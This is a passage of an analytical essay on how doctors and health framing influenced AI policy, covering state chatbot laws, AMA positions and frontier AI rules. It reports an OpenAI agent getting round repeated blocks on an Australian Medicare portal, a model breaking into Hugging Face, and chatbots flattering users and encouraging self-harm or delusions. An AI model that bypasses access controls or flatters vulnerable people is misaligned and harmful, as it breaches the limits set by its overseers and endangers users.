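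The founders cite the 2023 paper that called for a moratorium on developing self-improving AGI, but they do not repeat that call. They oppose deployment, a weaker demand that leaves companies free to build and test whatever they like. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July, one of the founders' own examples, was still being tested, so a rule that applied only to deployed systems might not have prevented the break-in.

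### The Australian incident

The founders open their article with an event from June 2026, citing a press conference by the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and reports by the BBC and the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. By their account, an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, had been given the task of researching public medical spending. On 18 June it gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The portal repeatedly blocked the agent, but it found ways around the blocks, retrieved public and non-public information, and wrote files to the internal server.

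OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing cases where its models had misbehaved. It told the Australian agency on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox, and Albanese made the incident public two weeks later. The agent may also have affected three other systems, including those of a national health statistics institute and Victoria's state health department. As far as anyone knows, it did not reach personal information.

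Doctors had lacked an example of a machine escaping its limits, and this one happened on a health agency's computers. If Engagious's focus groups are a guide, a real incident may also persuade people who are unmoved by experts' warnings.

However, the incident is better evidence about control than about health. No patient came to harm, and the agent would presumably have behaved the same way if its task had led it to a tax office. The founders add that similar behaviour in prescribing systems or patient monitors would put patients at direct risk. This prediction is plausible, but it concerns different computers with different defences. In a letter asking another physician to sign, Armitage mentioned the non-public files but not that the agent had apparently reached no personal data.

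### Six organisations and a different statement

That letter appears in Deaton (2026), *Physicians For AI Safety*, a post on a progressive political blog in Iowa. Deaton writes that doctors "quickly organized" the group after remarks by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and that the group issued its sentence together with "six prominent physician organizations". He seems to have merged two separate statements. If the organizations had issued the sentence together, theirs would be by far the broadest medical alliance on AI risk.

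At a summit in Washington on 29 September 2026, Kennedy said that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). He also cited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that doctors who did not check AI before diagnosing or prescribing were now committing malpractice. An OpenAI manager made much the same claim onstage. OpenAI and Anthropic helped sponsor the event.

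The six organisations responded almost immediately. Littrell dates their statement to 30 September, while the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) is dated 1 October. The other five were the American Medical Association (AMA) and the national bodies for family doctors, paediatricians, obstetricians and gynaecologists, and surgeons. Without naming anyone, they objected that claims like these "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust". They also said AI has "tremendous potential" and wanted patient safety and physicians' expertise to guide its use.

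Littrell quotes the statement at length, and none of the quoted passages concern pandemics, nuclear war or any danger from AI outside medicine. Armitage and his co-founders describe Physicians for AI Safety as an independent initiative of three physicians and don't mention the six organisations. In his letter, Armitage links its timing to Albanese's disclosure and doesn't mention Kennedy.

Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023. According to Kennedy, the health secretary, Altman later told him that doctors should consult AI about every diagnosis. The two views are compatible, but signing the statement evidently didn't make Altman an ally of doctors who wanted to slow down.

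### What the American Medical Association wants

Most of the AMA's positions in 2026 concern who makes medical decisions and who is responsible when they go wrong. At its annual meeting, delegates directed the AMA to seek laws on AI that diagnoses, prescribes or manages care with some autonomy. Such tools would have to work at the direction of the treating physician, and their makers would have to show with auditable data that the tools were safe and effective (Henry, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, later wrote a newspaper article about Utah's trial of autonomous prescribing.

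Delegates also addressed insurers' use of AI to refuse payment for treatment. They wanted insurers to tell the doctor and the patient the clinical logic, evidence and software version behind a refusal. Insurers' tools would be audited at least once a year, and again whenever the model, its training data or the relevant medical guidelines changed materially. These proposals are more precise than anything Physicians for AI Safety has proposed, and they address a harm that patients already experience.

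In August the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework on the doctor's role. The AMA's *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine* refers to five "enduring responsibilities", which include human connection and clinical judgement, according to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026). Whyte told Owens he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room.

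Some people in medicine have more confidence in AI. That same week *JAMA* published an article in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argued that AI equals or beats doctors at five kinds of mental work, including diagnosis and choosing treatments. They thought AI alone would probably do this work better than doctors using AI, and that it could be ready for many real settings by 2030. Whyte objected that some of their evidence came from simulations. If Emanuel and Khosla are right, the AMA's insistence on a physician in charge could harm patients, so the AMA needs evidence to treat that rule as the cautious choice.

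The AMA has an obvious interest of its own in how liability is assigned. In *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, Bruce (2026) reported on 29 October that the association wanted to divide responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also objected to indemnification clauses, contract terms that can make a buyer cover the seller's legal losses. In *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, Vaidya (2026) reported the AMA's argument that patients are safe only if everyone involved answers for their own part. Bettelheim (2026) later used a blunter headline, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*.

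Doctors have some reason to want protection. Richard Anderson, who runs a malpractice insurer, told an interviewer that a doctor who follows AI advice against the usual standard of care is exposed to a lawsuit if the patient does badly and gains no legal credit if the patient does well. In an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 81% said they used AI professionally, more than twice the share in 2023, and they named clear liability rules as a top regulatory priority.

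None of these measures would address a loss of control. A rule that a physician must direct every clinical tool would not have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal, because no physician was using the agent. Outside evaluation of advanced models, which the founders of Physicians for AI Safety want, would not settle who pays for a wrong diagnosis. The two groups could still campaign together for audits and openness about accidents, since each already wants some version of both.

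### Broader alliances

The AMA goes furthest beyond clinical care in its position on chatbots that people use without a doctor. It has asked Congress to strengthen safeguards for them, including limits on the data that companies collect and keep, and clear consent from users. Campaigners with no connection to medicine want similar things. One example is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026. Its organisers also published a poll in which 73% of voters supported protecting children and families from AI designed to create emotional attachment or dependency, against 15% who opposed strict limits. In the same poll, 72% thought AI companies should bear legal responsibility for harms.

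These percentages probably overstate how settled people's views are. In another question, 80% preferred keeping humans in charge, with "clear limits" and corporate accountability, to fast development with light regulation. The first option sounds much more attractive, and voters did not have to consider what they might give up for it. The poll does show why a medical association might join such an alliance. Its members could support the demands about children and liability without taking a position on extinction.

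Shared demands are weak evidence of an alliance. The AMA and the declaration's supporters could back the same chatbot bill for different reasons without ever speaking to each other. A joint letter to legislators, a shared budget, or a medical association signing a broader text and campaigning for it would be much stronger evidence.

### How much of a coalition exists

By those standards, the connections between doctors and the AI safety movement are still mostly personal. The best example is Ira Helfand of IPPNW, the only signatory Armitage names in his letter. Helfand co-wrote the 2019 editorial on autonomous weapons, so he connects the old campaign to the new one. But the founders invite only physicians, residents and medical students to sign, so he signed as an individual and did not commit IPPNW.

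The founders don't give the number of signatories or mention money or staff in either the article or the letter, though they may have more of all three than they describe. They were apparently still looking for recognition, because Armitage told the physician in the letter that a well-known name would "carry weight with colleagues who are unsure whether this is their concern".

The group started in September 2026, so it would be unfair to expect much more from it by early December. IPPNW also started small and took several years to grow. Three doctors in three countries, with a sentence that almost any colleague can sign, could start something similar.

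The plea for time is less convincing for the three years before that. In May 2023, two senior IPPNW officers had a paper in a respected journal, worldwide coverage and a specific demand. IPPNW already had members and national branches, and could have built a campaign on AGI from there. Yet Armitage and his colleagues set up their own organisation in 2026.

Their prospects may depend less on the number of signatures than on whether an established medical body adopts the cause. The AMA would bring the most influence in Washington, but its members use AI daily and expect the AMA to deal with liability first. The World Medical Association, the global federation of doctors' associations, is perhaps a likelier partner because it joined IPPNW in calling for the elimination of nuclear weapons. So far, though, its concerns about AI are close to the AMA's. In its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented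 Intelligence in Medical Care*, the federation prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because this reinforces the physician's role as "the final decision-maker".

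## Whether laws took up the medical framing

Lawmakers can use the language of health without being influenced by health professionals. Governments have regulated food, factories and medicines to protect health for well over a century, so a politician who calls a chatbot unhealthy may just be using language that is common in lawmaking. Health professionals are more likely to have influenced a law if it relies on health reasoning, they testified or officials cited their work, they made their case before lawmakers settled the text, and no other source explains the result equally well.

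Timing can rule out influence but can't prove it, as with the Soviet halt to nuclear tests. Shared distinctive wording is stronger evidence, because two groups rarely arrive at the same odd phrase by chance. Rival explanations are the hardest to exclude, since a grieving parent and a psychiatrist may ask for the same clause. What the health professionals wanted also matters. A psychiatrist who improves a chatbot bill has brought medicine into AI law, but has not advanced the moratorium that Federspiel and colleagues called for.

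The signs of medical influence are much clearer in American state laws on chatbots and mental health than in the rules and declarations on frontier AI.

### Reported harms from chatbots

Companion chatbots, such as those from Replika and Character.AI, act as a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations, and people also use ChatGPT this way. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis of a chatbot bill, lists several cases besides the suicide of Sewell Setzer. A Texas teenager with autism lost 20 pounds and withdrew from his family after a chatbot became his only confidant and encouraged him to harm himself. Another chatbot urged a user to start using methamphetamine again. Others told users that the FBI was watching them or that they were gods.

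The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (November 2025) warns of self-harm, eating disorders, delusions and dependence. It attributes much of the danger to developers training chatbots to agree with people. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who keeps asking for reassurance will keep getting it, and a chatbot may confirm a delusion that a therapist would question. The advisory also acknowledges that some young people have no other private or safe outlet.

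Research on general-purpose chatbots and mental health has relied on methods that "do not allow for strong conclusions". Studies have linked some apps built for mental health to less stress, loneliness and depression, but those apps also lack large, high-quality trials.

Individual cases show that these conversations happen, but not how often chatbots cause harm. If 10 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, about 10,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already desperate. Transcripts help because anyone can read what the chatbot wrote to a boy shortly before his death, but they can't show what he would have done without it.

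Experiments avoid some of these problems. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a study by Stanford computer scientists in which AI endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. A single flattering exchange made participants less willing to repair a quarrel. This is good evidence that flattery affects judgement, but not that it causes illness.

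All this justifies precautions that impose little burden, such as referring a suicidal user to a helpline, but it less clearly justifies tighter restrictions on adults. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the California bill, arguing that nobody had shown chatbot addiction to be serious enough for the government to intervene.

### Illinois and the licensed therapist

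The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* restricted AI therapy in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may offer therapy to the public, including therapy by AI over the internet. Therapists may use AI to book appointments, handle bills and keep notes, but they need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, talk to clients therapeutically or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves the plan. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

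The Illinois law's reasoning is medical, but older than any medical warning about AI. States have long controlled who may treat patients, and Illinois legislators grouped AI with other "unlicensed or unqualified providers". The law is stricter than premarket approval, since even an AI that did better than therapists in clinical trials would be illegal because its maker has no way to submit the evidence. The law also protects therapists from competition, so concern for patients may not be the only reason for it.

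The law leaves a large gap because it exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy and defines therapeutic communication as something that happens "in a clinical or professional setting". A company could probably avoid the law by selling its chatbot as a friend, though a lonely teenager might use it the same way as one sold as a therapist.

The psychologists' November advisory came too late to influence Illinois, or California's first chatbot law in October. But the association had issued one on AI and adolescents in June 2025. In September, one of its senior psychologists, Mitch Prinstein, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Setzer's mother and Adam Raine's father also testified. Vaile Wright, also of the association, addressed an FDA advisory committee on 6 November (Wright, 2025, slides in *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*). So federal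 officials had heard directly from health professionals, although Congress has passed less chatbot legislation than the states have.

### California's first chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, requires a company to tell people that a companion chatbot is artificial if they might reasonably mistake it for a human. The company may not offer the chatbot without a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, including referral of suicidal users to a crisis service. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

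Health reasoning appears throughout the bill's history. Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, wrote of "grave risks to our health and safety". From July 2027, companies must report annually to the state public health department's Office of Suicide Prevention. The committee's analyst wrote that these reports "serve an important public health goal".

Doctors also supported the bill before it passed. Three of the eight organisations registered in favour in July 2025 represented paediatricians, child psychiatrists and psychiatrists. When the governor signed it, Senator Steve Padilla's office quoted Jodi Halpern, a physician and bioethicist, in *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* on a "public health obligation to protect vulnerable populations". Part of her argument was that social media had raised the risk of suicide among minors and that companion chatbots appeared at least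 as addictive. That comparison is a reason to monitor chatbots, but it can't establish how much harm they do.

In their letter of support, the paediatricians put the most emphasis on limiting rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals, a technique that can lead to compulsive use. The July draft contained this limit, but legislators left it out of the final law after the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that it restricted speech. They also removed independent audits, which industry groups had called too onerous.

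The safety reports became less useful too. The draft required companies to count conversations in which they detected suicidal thoughts, and cases in which the chatbot itself raised the subject. The second count would have resembled a report of a drug's side effects, because it recorded something the product did. Under the final law, companies count only referrals to crisis services and describe their protocols. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in danger, that detection has improved, or that more people use the product. Companies must still measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", but they don't have to report the measurements.

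Bereaved parents probably influenced the bill more than doctors did. Padilla cited Setzer's death when explaining the bill, and Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, testified at several hearings. The committee's analyst drew cases from newspapers and broadcasters, not medical journals, and did not cite the 2023 paper by Federspiel and colleagues. The bill passed 59 to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate, so it probably did not depend on the paediatricians.

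In *AI can be a transformative health tool. It can also cause harm*, physician and epidemiologist Jay Varma calls the law a milestone but doubts that it will work. He points out that a person can know a chatbot isn't human and still become attached to it, and that companies may avoid finding out how old their users are. He considers extinction from AI unlikely but not impossible, and suicide the more pressing concern for now. His article is a good example of the harm-spectrum approach, but he wrote it after the law had passed.

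### The chatbot laws of 2026

By September 2026, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to AI, to detect suicidal users, and to refer them to help. Nine of the laws take effect in 2027.

Oregon's law draws most clearly on medical thinking. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, the company must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot intervenes further. Intelligibberish's *78 AI Chatbot Bills in 27 States* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Lisa Reynolds, is a paediatrician. Washington's law covers eating disorders as well as suicide and requires hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

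Twelve similar laws are not independent evidence of medical influence, however, because a legislature can copy another state's crisis protocol without consulting a psychiatrist. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* describes how Oregon and Washington built on California's law.

Connecticut went further by forbidding companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if they can reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. This is close to the strong version of the precautionary principle, because the state doesn't have to wait for a child to be harmed. California's legislature passed a similar bill, AB 1064, in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* shows that the bill's supporters included California's paediatricians and Encode, the youth group that had campaigned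 for AI licensing with the Future of Life Institute. Doctors and AI safety campaigners therefore worked for the same bill, but it was about chatbots for children, and Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, had brought them together.

California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose family had pressed for protections, as CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* reported. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), matches several of the psychologists' recommendations. Most of the new duties begin in July 2027.

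| Psychologists' advice, November 2025 | SB 243, October 2025 | SB 1119, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage breaks | Reminder every three hours for known minors | Default limits for children of one hour per session and two hours a day |
| Limit the chatbot's memory | No rule | Off by default for children, with exceptions from age 16 |
| Connect people in crisis with human help | Referral for all users | For children in imminent danger, also notice to a parent or direct access to a helpline |
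| Test systems open to children independently before release | No rule | Company assesses the risks itself before release; outside auditors check compliance |
| Stop chatbots posing as licensed professionals | No rule | Measures against diagnosing or treating children, except with FDA-regulated devices |

The November advisory can't have inspired the break reminders, because California had already required them. The limits on memory and the assessment before release came later, so the advisory may have influenced those. But the Privacy Committee's analysis traces the bill to a ballot measure on chatbots that Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed early in 2026. They dropped the measure after other campaigners objected, and legislators built on its framework. Without a citation or a drafter's account, the bill's resemblance to the advisory is weak evidence of influence.

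SB 1119 is more precautionary than SB 243, but it doesn't require premarket approval by a regulator. Each company judges its own product. It must name any child safety experts it consulted on new test methods, but it doesn't have to consult any. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law, and *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's part in negotiating it.

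Legislators who used health language did not always take it from health professionals. At the signing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told reporters of a youth mental health crisis that she and her colleagues knew from raising teenagers: "There isn't one of us that hasn't seen it first hand." The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) refers to a "societal loneliness epidemic", an idea the US surgeon general had promoted in a 2023 advisory.

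New York followed on 28 October. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), the law bans a dozen chatbot features in conversations with children, including flattery and claims to have emotions. The attorney general can sue for damages or to have a chatbot shut down. Public health campaigners usually prefer design rules like this one, which don't rely on a child to heed a warning. But a policy analyst complained that several of the banned features were vague, which could make the law hard to enforce.

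### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe the main charge as deception. The states allege that OpenAI told parents and the public its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and collecting children's data without proper consent. Courts have not yet tested these claims.

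The complaints also cover agents that commit computer crimes and cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa adds a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. The attorneys general have put a child's suicide and an escaped AI agent in the same document, much as writers who take the harm-spectrum approach do, but they connect the two through consumer law rather than health. Their main charge would be much weaker if OpenAI had described every danger honestly, even though the dangers would worry a public health officer just as much.

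The lawyers modelled the eight suits against OpenAI on social media litigation, and many of the claims repeat those made against Meta. Meta settled with the states over children's safety in August, for $18 billion according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). The eight suits share counsel and long identical passages, so they reflect one legal strategy, not eight independent judgements about the evidence.

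In an earlier letter to AI developers, quoted by the Privacy Committee, 42 attorneys general put a psychological concern into legal terms. They called flattering and delusional answers "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate people into acting against their interests. Psychologists may have helped the attorneys general understand the harm, but the attorneys general could already sue under existing laws.

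### Health and control in the EU AI Act

The first article of the European Union's AI Act aims for a "high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights. This wording is weak evidence that the medical framing influenced the Act, because the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, two years before Federspiel and colleagues published their paper, and EU treaties have used almost the same phrase about health and safety since the 1980s.

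The Commission modelled the Act on its rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those rules, a manufacturer checks a risky product against legal requirements before selling it, sometimes with an outside body, and monitors it afterwards. In 2000, the Commission had also set out how it would apply the precautionary principle to human health as well as the environment. Older product law therefore explains both the health language and much of the precaution in the Act. Public health had some influence on that law, but not through warnings about AI.

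The rules for general-purpose models are a better test, because negotiators settled them in 2023, after the doctors had spoken out. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act defines these risks partly by their effects on public health, but the definition also lists safety, public security and fundamental rights, and it doesn't mention illness or medical care.

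Another phrase in the introductory part of the final AI Act, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", has a clearer origin. The same words appear in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU issued on 1 November 2023 at a British summit on frontier AI. The wording is distinctive, negotiators reached their deal on the Act about five weeks after the summit, and the Act attributes the concern to international approaches. "Alignment" in this sense is a term from AI safety research, not medicine.

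In the Bletchley Declaration, governments mentioned health chiefly as a field that AI could improve. They warned of "catastrophic" harm and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. People who worked on biological weapons and AI safety had been warning of an engineered epidemic for years, so the mention of biotechnology isn't evidence that the doctors who warned about AI in 2023 influenced the declaration.

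### The Paris Call and the bills in Congress

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts resemble drug safety reporting, but AI policy researchers had been proposing incident reports for years, and after the summer's break-ins companies could see their use without a medical analogy.

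Members of the US Congress have made stronger proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three, none of which had become law by 4 December. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create a regulator but no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

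The MONITOR Act is the closest to medical regulation because its central idea is also the basis of drug licensing. But Congress could have taken that idea from Tutt or the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had already proposed it for AI, or from aircraft regulation. All three proposals would also put the regulator in the Commerce Department, an odd choice for anyone who sees AI mainly as a threat to health.

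The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth come closest to the doctors' moratorium, though they would slow AI development rather than stop it. The pause letter is again an earlier and much better-known source. Hearing records could still reveal a medical contribution. A physician's testimony for approval before release, or a committee report that relied on the 2023 paper, would be better evidence than a bill's resemblance to FDA procedures.

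### Parents, scientists and incidents

The parents' campaign is the strongest rival explanation for the chatbot laws. Garcia and the Raines had each lost a son and could describe what a chatbot had written to him, and both families sued. California named a law after one of the boys. Child-safety groups then organised the campaign and did much of the drafting. Doctors supported these efforts early and in public, but legislators would probably have required helpline referrals without the doctors' support. Medical influence is more plausible for narrower provisions, such as Oregon's requirement of clinical expertise, where lawmakers needed knowledge that parents and lawyers didn't have.

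These explanations also overlap. A parent needs to persuade legislators that a death was more than a private tragedy, and a psychiatrist can help by explaining how the same design might endanger other children. The psychiatrist needs cases that people will remember. It may be more useful to ask which clauses would be missing if one of them had not taken part than to ask which of them caused the law.

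AI scientists' warnings are enough to explain Bletchley, where governments used the scientists' vocabulary. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins also help explain the proposals of late 2026, because they gave legislators real cases, which the doctors' paper could not. The break-ins can't explain the AI Act or Bletchley, which came years earlier.

Medicine may also have shaped the chatbot laws through the debate over social media. In May 2023, the same month as the doctors' paper, the US surgeon general issued an advisory on social media and young people's mental health. Officials and campaigners spent the next three years arguing about addictive design, anxious teenagers and companies that put attention before safety. When chatbots became popular with the same teenagers, legislators already had a medical way of talking about such products. The advisory probably did far more to prepare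 legislators for SB 243 than anything doctors had written about AGI.
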